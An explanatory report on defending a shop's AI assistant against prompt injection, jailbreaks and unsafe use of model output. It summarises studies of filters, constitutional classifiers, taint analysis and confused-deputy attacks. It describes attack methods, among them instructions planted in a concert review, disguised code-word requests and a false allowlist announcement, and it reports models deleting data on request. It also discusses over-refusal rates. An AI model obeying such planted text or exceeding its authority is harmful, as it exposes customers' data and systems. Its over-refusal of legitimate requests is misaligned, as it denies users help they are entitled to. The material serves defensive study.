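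Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, a security firm, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence, and real attackers look for cases that the testers missed. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its card.

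TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. TechRepublic points out that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. xAI reports a 33% attack success rate for Grok 4.20 on AgentDojo, a public test, but the tests differ, so the figures can't be compared directly.

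The indirect rate matters more to the shop because attackers reach it by email. At 3.77%, about 38 of every thousand hostile emails would succeed if the shop's system resembled the setup in OpenAI's tests.

### Open-weight models

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further. Natanzi and Tang list fine-tuning that removes safeguards among the vulnerabilities of the training stage. Training on compliant answers to harmful requests makes the model more likely to comply, through the same process that taught it to refuse. The person running the model can also delete the system prompt. The developer cannot take back copies already downloaded.

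OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how someone can train a second model on a protected model's outputs, even when that model's weights are private. The second model may acquire some of the first one's abilities without its safeguards. Even harmless answers about programming may teach it skills that are useful for attacks.

Akiri and colleagues tested nine deployments of models from 2023 to 2025, some closed and some with open weights, in 24 categories of harm. Their risk score combined how often each model refused with how often it gave a defective response. They found widespread weaknesses, and many prompts that worked on one model also worked on others. Some models produced harmful output with little or no manipulation.

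The study can't show how much of any difference comes from openness. Its open-weight models included Qwen 3 1.7B and Mistral 7B, which are small enough to run on a laptop, while the closed ones included Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model. A small model may refuse less reliably because it is small or because its developer spent less on safety training. All of the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current open-weight models compare with closed ones.

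### The cost of refusing too much

Training a model to refuse anything that sounds dangerous could prevent nearly all harmful answers, but the model would also refuse a nurse asking about overdoses or one of the shop's customers asking which oven cleaner gives off toxic fumes. Anthropic's results show a milder version of this tradeoff. The claude.ai configuration cut Opus 5's harmful responses by 60% but raised its over-refusals about fivefold, from 0.09% to 0.47%. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of harmless responses and also the most over-refusals, about one in 65 legitimate requests. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, its programming agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

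On the API, however, Fable 5 gave fewer harmful responses than Opus 5 and refused fewer legitimate requests, so better training can improve both at once. The over-refusal test uses only sensitive subjects, so most users would see fewer refusals than these rates suggest, though people who work on dangerous subjects would see more. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5, released in 2025, over-refused mainly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

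The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers consider OpenAI's limits on defenders' access a handicap, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

Some developers respond by having the model answer only the safe part of a request. If asked how a poison works, for instance, a model might explain the symptoms and treatment but not how to make the poison. OpenAI calls this approach safe completions, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate evaluations of it for users under 18 and for agents. A partial answer can still reveal too much. Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes explained its refusals at such length that the explanations were useful in themselves. When it declined to help with a coordinated campaign of fake social media posts, it gave details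 that could help the user anticipate how platforms detect such campaigns.

Another response is to give different customers different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same model. Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which rely on separate classifiers. Organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

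### What the model doesn't know about its output

Even a model that refused every harmful request and answered every legitimate one could harm a connected system, because it may lack information about which software will process its answer. Suppose a customer who is building a recipe website asks a shop's AI assistant how to make a button that opens a message. A correct answer to this harmless request contains a few lines of working code. The code doesn't run if a clerk reads the answer as plain text, but a browser may run it if the shop's software inserts the answer unchecked into a web page. The customer's button does no damage, but an attacker's code could reach the browser the same way.

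Neither refusal training nor instruction ranking addresses this directly. An annotator comparing two responses normally can't know whether a future customer will send the text to a browser, a database or a command shell. The shop's engineers do know, and they can say in the system prompt that replies will appear on a web page and must not contain code. The model will probably follow that instruction most of the time, but when it doesn't, the browser will run whatever code reaches it.

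## Filters on prompts and outputs

A filter on the model's output gives the shop another chance to keep code out of the customer's browser. Because the filter is separate from the model, the shop can add a filter to a rented model and replace that filter later without retraining the model.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filters use pattern rules. A programmer describes harmful text, often as a regular expression (a compact notation for patterns of characters), and the filter blocks whatever matches. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 such rules that read the actions an agent proposes and return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or send to a person for review. Rules like these are fast, and anyone can read them to see why they blocked something. But because they match characters rather than meaning, a rule against one command for deleting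 files misses a different command with the same effect, and it may block a help page that explains the first.

To build a trained classifier, developers label many texts as harmful or harmless under a written policy and train a model to predict the labels. The classifier typically scores how likely a new text is to break the policy. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are published filters built this way from language models.

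The shop could also skip the training and ask a general-purpose model, called a judge, whether a text breaks the shop's rules. It can then change its policy just by editing the judge's prompt. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports that judges are flexible and can explain their decisions, but are sensitive to how the prompt words the question. It also reports that earlier audits found that a text's style or an unfamiliar kind of material can change how much harm judges miss. Since a judge is itself a language model, an attacker who writes the text it reads can also include a prompt injection aimed at the judge.

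Specialised classifiers can still have this problem. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that two of ten published filters sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of one filter's responses and 11.1% of the other's.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display an answer as they generate it. If a filter checks only complete answers, the software must either delay the display or risk the user reading harmful text before the filter blocks it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's solution, an output classifier that estimates after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, given the part written so far. When the estimate passes a set limit, the software stops the answer.

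The software has to act on the score promptly, though. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had defeated the system completely. The shop can avoid this problem for database queries and shell commands because nobody is watching them appear, so the software can hold each one until the filter has read all of it.

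A filter that reads only the output can also miss harmful answers. In later tests, attackers got models to answer in code words that looked innocent without the question, or scattered a request in pieces through a longer text. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these disguises also made the model less capable. Two attacks that combined them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

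Cunningham and colleagues also used linear probes. While a model computes each token, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and a probe calculates a weighted sum of these to get a score for harm. Because the model produces the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. However, the shop can't add a probe to a rented model, because it has no access to the activations.

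### Misses and false alarms

The filter's operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections, which are harmful texts that the filter lets through, but increases false alarms, which are harmless texts that it blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms.

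Even a low false-alarm rate can produce a lot of false alarms, because most text is harmless. Suppose an application produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |
| Let through | 50 | 994,005 | 994,055 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

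Only 950 of the 5,945 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. If harmful outputs were ten times rarer and the filter stayed the same, about 2% would be correct. The share of correct alarms depends on how common harmful output is in the shop's own traffic, so the shop can't work it out from the supplier's test results alone.

The 5% miss rate is also more serious when someone can try repeatedly. If each harmful attempt has a 5% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. As with the injection attempts against Claude, real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

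### Why a second filter adds less than expected

A natural response is to add another filter. If each of two filters misses 5% of harmful texts, multiplying the rates gives 0.25%, or between two and three misses per thousand. This is correct only if the filters err independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that read the same text:

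P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When ρ is 0, the joint miss rate is the product p₁p₂. When both filters miss the same 5% of harmful texts, ρ is 1 and the second filter catches nothing that the first missed. If each filter misses 5% and ρ is 0.43, both miss about 2.3% of harmful texts, roughly nine times the product of 0.25%.

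A correlation of 0.43 between two judges' errors is realistic. Yang tested filters on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5%, so both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual rate was 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Some of this correlation may arise because certain actions are hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of it to difficulty, depending on how difficulty is measured.

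Adding the pattern rules to one of those judges worked better. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, but the pair missed 1.3%, about what multiplying their separate miss rates predicts. This makes sense because a rule that matches characters and a model that interprets text miss different things. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern with jailbreaks. A probe and a separate classifier agreed less with each other than two separate classifiers did, and made a stronger combination.

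A second filter from the same supplier probably adds little of this diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. Accurate models also tended to share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

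A second filter can still help. Yang's pair of judges missed about half as much as either judge alone. But a second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter independently flags 0.5% of harmless cases, and the application blocks whatever either one flags, false alarms in the earlier example rise from 4,995 to nearly 10,000.

Yang's encouraging result for rules also comes from a test without an adaptive attacker, one who adjusts to the filters. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without such an attacker, the rules' miss rate rose to 52.9% on a set of actions involving cloud services, databases and other areas they did not target. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers, though against a small model from 2023. In their tests, one guard classifier cut an attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a much smaller budget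 still succeeded 19% of the time.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The most thoroughly tested filters come from Anthropic. Their developers begin with a constitution, a set of written rules about what to allow and what to restrict. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes example prompts and answers for each category, and software translates and paraphrases them and disguises them with known jailbreak techniques. The filters are classifiers trained on these examples. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples.

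Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary claude.ai traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

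An improved version was much more practical. It refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds withheld from its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 95% figure comes from an automated test on chemical weapons, not from people trying to defeat the improved version.

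Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed with a cascade, in which a small filter checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. In the final system, a probe checks every answer and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic compared four designs, classing an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

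| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The large drop in compute removes one of the main practical objections to filtering everything. The differences in robustness are less certain. The last three rates are based on two, five and one vulnerabilities respectively, so chance could explain their order. The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own reimplementation of the older system flagged only 0.073%. The share of traffic flagged is also not a false-alarm rate,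 because some flags may be correct.

In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The results are strong, but they cover a narrow subject, and the company that built the filters ran the tests. The shop shouldn't expect a general filter to protect it as well against a false refund.

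### Filters that a company can rent or download

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud providers. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems. The tests ended before 10 March 2025, so the providers may have changed their filters since. The researchers set every filter to its strictest level and sent each provider 123 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 benign ones.

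| Provider | Jailbreak prompts blocked by the input filter | Benign prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more benign prompts. Most of its false alarms were on mathematics questions. All three filters wrongly blocked at least one request to review ordinary code, and code reviews accounted for every false alarm on Platforms 1 and 2. These errors could be a problem for a company whose assistant regularly handles database queries and maintenance scripts.

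To test the output filters, Unit 42 switched off the input filters. The three platforms used the same language model, which refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks because of its safety training. Of the other 14, the three platforms' output filters caught 9, 13 and 8. Another table in the same article lists only 2, 1 and 0, perhaps because it counts only prompts that had already passed an input filter. On either count, the model's refusals stopped far more jailbreaks than the output filters did.

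Young's test of ten downloadable filters raises the concern that good scores may not carry over to new attacks. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections, but only 33.8% of 145 prompts created for the study, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research. The filter's training data may have included the public prompts or very similar ones.

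These accuracy figures are hard to compare directly because the new set had a larger share of harmful prompts. It contained 135 of them, while about three in five of the public prompts were harmful. A filter that misses many harmful prompts will therefore score lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of them in both. This seems to explain most of the fall for Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, from 51.1% to 24.8%, since Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of harmful prompts in each set. It can't explain the fall for Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

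Newer comparisons also show filters making very different tradeoffs. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives these averages across several test collections:

| Filter | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

Test collections usually contain more borderline material than ordinary traffic, so the shop would probably get fewer false alarms than this. Still, none of these filters comes close to the 5% and 0.5% in the worked example.

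Results also vary by subject. *BELLS-O* (2026) measured how often filters detected harmful answers in each of 11 categories. OpenAI's moderation model caught 90% of the harmful answers about cyberattacks but only 46% of those about privacy. Llama Guard 4 caught 86% and 69%, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 caught 98% and 93%. The shop's main secret is its customers' data, so it would learn more from the privacy figures than from an average.

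### What a content filter doesn't know

Nearly all of these tests measure how well filters recognise content harm. Like refusal training, a filter built to do this ignores where the text will go. Suppose the shop's assistant writes a command that deletes everything in a folder. In a chat window, the command is a useful answer to an engineer who has asked how to clear old files. In the command shell, it deletes the files, which is fine if the folder holds last year's logs but disastrous if it holds the website. The text may differ only in the folder's name, or not at all if the two machines arrange their folders differently. A filter that receives only the text can't tell these cases apart, however well developers train it.

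Developers began using content filters to protect connected systems when models first got code interpreters, tools that run the code a model writes. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) found that Meta's Llama 3 models complied with between 1% and 26% of prompts that were clearly malicious or asked them to abuse an interpreter. They recommended using the filter Llama Guard 3, which they described as effective. But their tests used single prompts without jailbreaks, and a filter can recognise an openly malicious request much more easily than a destructive command written in response to an innocent request.

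Later tests suggest that content filters transfer poorly to agents. In *StepGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, each with 8 billion parameters, scored lower than a general-purpose Qwen model half their size on most tests of whole action sequences. Using content filters on agents can also cause false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical surroundings, found that Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked them at the perception stage but 18.39% when it checked the concrete plan of action. This is probably because verbs for physical actions seem more dangerous out of context.

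A filter built for actions can do better, because the software can pass it the name of the tool and the values the model is trying to send. The shop's filter might hold any update that changes more than one order. Someone still has to define what is normal, and the filter can't recognise a planted refund for one order unless it also receives the clerk's request.

### How far to rely on a filter

There is still a fairly strong case for using filters. Anthropic's figures show that a developer with access to the model can build one that needs very little compute, and a company can change a pattern rule in minutes. Filters also help people find harmful outputs and repeated attacks. In the worked example, only one flagged output in six is harmful, but a person reading flagged outputs finds harmful ones about 160 times as often as someone reading outputs at random. If the shop's filter blocks several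 emails from one sender in an hour, the engineers can block the sender before another attempt gets through.

This last use, detection, doesn't require the filter to be perfect, but relying on the filter for protection is different. A company that does so may feel safe giving the assistant permissions it would otherwise withhold. The miss rate then matters a great deal, but the company probably doesn't know it, since the published rates come from other people's texts and attackers choose texts that the filter is likely to miss. The miss rate also doesn't measure how much damage each miss can do. Among the 50 harmful outputs that pass in the example, one might be an insulting reply to a customer and another a command that marks every order in the database as refunded.

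## How generated text takes effect in a connected system

A command that marks every order as refunded does nothing while it is only text. To do damage, it has to reach the order database, and the database has to carry it out. A harmful output compromises a system when four conditions hold:

- The model writes harmful text.
- The text reaches a sink that interprets it, such as a browser, a database or a command shell.
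- The sink has authority over something worth protecting.
- Nothing adequate checks the text on the way.

Anyone who thinks a particular system is safe has to believe that at least one of these conditions does not hold for it. People dispute each of the conditions, and they are sometimes right.

### A worked example with 10,000 hostile inputs

Suppose attackers send the shop 10,000 hostile emails, and the assistant writes harmful output in response to 2% of them, or 200. Half of these outputs reach a sink, while the rest appear as plain text in front of a clerk. Of the 100 that arrive, a fifth get past the checks, which leaves 20 compromises. In symbols,

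compromises = N × P(H) × P(S | H) × P(U | H, S).

N is the number of hostile inputs. H is the event that the model writes harmful output, S that the output reaches a sink, and U that it arrives unchecked. The vertical bar means "given". The example assumes that every sink controls something worth protecting. If only a quarter of the 20 outputs reached such a sink, there would be five compromises.

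| Change | Harmful outputs | Reach a sink | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| The model writes harmful output for 1% of inputs, not 2% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| A tenth of harmful outputs reach a sink, not half | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| The checks miss 2% of what arrives, not 20% | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Attackers send 50,000 emails | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. But the shop can reduce some factors more than others. Nobody knows how to get the model's rate to zero, and the attackers decide how many emails to send. The shop can, however, disconnect the command shell right away, so that no output reaches it.

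The shop also has to measure each rate on the cases left after the previous step. Suppose the developer halves the model's rate of harmful output, but the new training stops only clumsy attacks that the checks were already catching. Then 100 harmful outputs remain, 50 reach a sink, and the same 20 get past the checks. The new training has prevented no compromises, and the miss rate has risen from 20% to 40% even though the checks haven't changed.

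### When the model refuses to write it

Developers often reply that a well-trained model won't write the harmful text. Some evidence supports this. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce each attack in the closed prompt-injection reports for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only six attacks still worked. They credit the models' safety training with stopping the others.

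This reply is good enough when attackers get few attempts and a single failure does little harm. It is weaker for the shop, which accepts email from anyone. It may also hold only temporarily, because safety training doesn't repair the software around the model, so old attacks may work again if the shop switches to a cheaper model. A model can also write a destructive command by mistake, without any attacker.

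Researchers have studied this condition much more than what happens after the model writes something. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Two thirds were about prompt injection, jailbreaks and similar attacks on the model's input. Only four (4.7%) were about tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes.

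### Following data from source to sink

The main objection to the second condition is that much of what a model writes never takes effect in software. Security engineers can often test that objection with source-to-sink analysis, a method older than language models. A source is a place where an outsider's data enters a program, such as the customer's email. An analysis tool marks the data as tainted and follows it through the code. Any copy of a tainted value is also tainted, but the mark disappears if the program replaces the value with a fixed one. When tainted data reaches a sink, the tool reports a possible flaw. By then the data has crossed a trust boundary, the point where it passes from a less trusted component to a more trusted one.

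*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates the method with three agent tools. A search for dangerous operations would flag all three because they contain the same command-running operation. One passes the agent's input straight to the operation. Another first overwrites the input with a constant, so an attacker's input has no effect. The third passes the input on but has a list of permitted values to check it against.

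Taint analysis follows untrusted data through a program's code, but a model call interrupts it because there is no code to read between the prompt and the output. According to Xu and colleagues, common tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep cannot track data through the call. An engineer could treat every output as tainted, which produces many false alarms, or treat every output as clean and miss real attacks.

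Xu and colleagues' method, PRISM, estimates which inputs to a prompt influence the output. It sorts them into five levels according to how much survives:

| What survives of the input | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact words | "GDP of France" reappears in the answer |
| The meaning, in other words | "Fix the login bug" becomes "resolve the authentication issue" |
| A compressed version | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
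| A signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
| Nothing | The output shows no trace of the input |

PRISM also considers whether the output is ordinary language, structured data or something executable. Together with patterns found in real programs, these two scales give a taxonomy of 25 labels, and an input can have several. To build it, the researchers took Python programs from GitHub, filled the variable parts of their prompts with plausible values, and ran them, which produced 8,119 input-output pairs. Three models from different developers then labelled every pair. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labelled.

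Only 7% of the inputs left no trace in the output, so the customer's email will nearly always influence what the assistant writes. Whether that influence reaches a sink depends heavily on the form of the output. In a smaller test set, inputs reached the sink in 7 of 8 cases when the model turned them into shell commands, 52 of 61 when it turned them into program code, 4 of 20 when it used them to make yes-or-no decisions, and 0 of 11 when it wrote general summaries. The objection that text never takes effect is therefore strong for a program that only displays summaries and weak for one that runs generated code. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm if it determines whether a refund is approved.

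### How accurate the analysis is

That test set contained 353 pairs of an input and a sink, from 62 files. Three reviewers judged by majority vote whether an attacker who controlled the input could get content through the model to the sink. They found 110 real flows and 243 pairs with none. The counts below follow from the published precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real flows that the method finds). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

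| Method | Real flows found, of 110 | False alarms, of 243 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every output as tainted | 110 | 243 | 47.5% |
| Ask a model directly (best of four) | 75 | 54 | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four models) | 103 | 39 | 81.7% |

With the other three models, PRISM scored between 78.6% and 80.5%. It also correctly classified all six OpenClaw flaws before and after repair, though twelve cases are too few to show much.

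The improvement is large, but the taxonomy probably explains only part of it. PRISM first uses the labels to discard ignored inputs, then asks a model whether the remaining outputs reach the sink. Only 30 of the 353 pairs had the label for ignored inputs, so the first step can't have removed most of the false alarms. Asking two narrow questions instead of one broad one seems to have helped more.

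A follow-up by the same lead author examines the model's internal computation instead. A transformer, the usual design for language models, moves information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each position t, an attention head gives every earlier position i a weight, a(t, i). Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, add up the weights on the tokens S that came from one input:

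m(t, S) = Σ a(t, i), for all i in S.

It can be proved that a small change in an input cannot affect the output if no chain of attention connects them, but also that an input with a very small attention weight can still decide the answer. The tool Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which weights matter, and sets its cut-off to miss about 1% of real flows from input to output. At that setting, it correctly discarded 43.9% to 65.6% of the inputs that had no influence, depending on the model. Across 2,103 groups of related repositories, 12% to 14% of inputs had no influence on the output.

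Sightline needs only one extra pass through a model, which takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, and an open model can replace a rented one. Its 1% figure is an average that holds when new calls resemble the examples used to set the cut-off, and attackers have a strong incentive to send calls that don't.

### Authority and the confused deputy

A sink that interprets hostile text may still have no power to do damage. A sandbox with no data and no network connection can run a destructive command harmlessly. A customer who gets the assistant to cancel their own order gains nothing if the website already has a cancel button. The objection to the third condition holds whenever the text can do only what its author was already allowed to do.

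Access control fails when the assistant has more authority than the people who influence it. A customer can't read a neighbour's order, but the assistant can read every order because it serves every customer. If the customer persuades it to look up the neighbour's order, the database receives a valid query from an account with the right permissions. The assistant has become a confused deputy, and the database can't detect this because the query doesn't show which customer made the request.

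Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a similar documented case. A company's public chatbot took an order number from a user's message and passed it to a lookup function, which never checked whose order it was. The chatbot disclosed other customers' email and delivery addresses. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and an attacker could try them one by one because nothing limited the number of requests.

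Assistants often have this much authority. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 programs that offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for such connections. Of the programs' 1,856 tools, 14.8% had access to the web, 7.1% to databases, 6.1% to files and 5.0% to a terminal. Another 44.4% operated an outside platform. The risky tools also appeared in products that weren't made for programmers.

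### TicketOracle: one flaw and seven models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a fictional concert-ticket website with an AI assistant, to study the confused deputy experimentally. The assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. It ran on the same machine as an administrative interface that could list users' personal details and delete accounts. The interface had no password because it accepted requests only from that machine, so the assistant could reach it but outsiders couldn't.

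In four scenarios the attacker typed requests into the chat. They tried to find out whether a service was running, read the user records, delete something, or delete something through an address that returned an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and an innocent user later asked about that concert. The researchers ran each scenario ten times per model in April 2026. This table gives the number of successes out of ten with an ordinary system prompt, except in the last column:

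| Model | Find a service | Read records | Delete | Delete, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
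| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The website was the same in every row, so the differences come from the models. Two models resisted every attack, which supports the view that a good model can prevent an attack on badly designed software. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-oss always carried out the ordinary deletion and never the deletion with an empty reply. Both deletions have the same effect on the website's data, so these models' refusals evidently depended on something other than the consequences.

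The hardened prompt listed the addresses that the assistant was allowed to fetch and told the model to refuse all others. As with any rule in a system prompt, no code enforced the list. The prompt stopped every direct attack on every model, but the planted review still got Llama 3.3 to fetch the forbidden records ten times out of ten.

Llama's rise from six successes to ten doesn't show that hardening made things worse, because the researchers also changed the planted text, adding a false announcement that the list now included the forbidden address. They also ran all ten trials in a single conversation, so the model's earlier answers stayed in its context. Claude's refusals grew shorter as the requests repeated, so the trials influenced one another. Even if they had been independent, zero successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

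### Whether anything checks the text on the way

The objection to the fourth condition is that real software has checks, so a path to a dangerous operation doesn't prove that anyone can exploit it. Cui's evidence supports this. In 67 repositories of agent software, his tool found 23,866 operations that could affect security, with evidence that outside data might influence 41.15% of them and signs of a possible check on 12.88%. He also compiled 22 cases with evidence from attempts to reproduce them. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and in the other 20 a check held under the conditions he tested.

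Those 22 cases came from 13 repositories in a pilot study, so they don't show what share of all 23,866 operations is safe. Cui is the only author, and the work has not been peer reviewed. But the warning against counting sinks is sound, and other researchers follow it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) uses long lists of sinks only to find candidates, and reports a flaw only after confirming that tainted data reaches the sink and that the flaw is exploitable.

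A visible check may still be inadequate. Shi and colleagues describe a tool that converted web pages to plain text and could be made to fetch private pages from its own server. A contributor added a test that rejected private addresses, but another user pointed out that the test had known bypasses inherited from an earlier project. The model can't be relied on to fill such gaps because it is given a tool's description but not its code. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions mentioned any security restriction.

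So the objection holds when a check covers every path to the sink and tests what the sink will do with the text. Filters based only on how the text looks miss harmful output at the rates already described.

### LiLCVE: vulnerabilities that need a model

All four conditions have come together in released software. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Five researchers read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches. They judged that 116 of the flaws were related to language model systems, and that an attacker needed the model's participation to exploit only 41 of those. The other 75 could be exploited without it, for instance through a malicious file or an ordinary web request.

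The dataset, LiLCVE, sorts the 41 by what the software does with the model's output:

| What happens | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Software executes code or an expression that the model generated | 20 |
| A database executes a query that the model generated | 7 |
| The model chooses a tool or its inputs, and the tool does something privileged | 7 |
| A page displays the model's output unsafely | 4 |
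| Software misinterprets the output while parsing it or passing it on | 3 |

The databases rate 21 of the flaws (51.2%) as critical. This would be expected if running generated code often gives an attacker control of a whole machine, but it may also reflect which flaws people choose to report.

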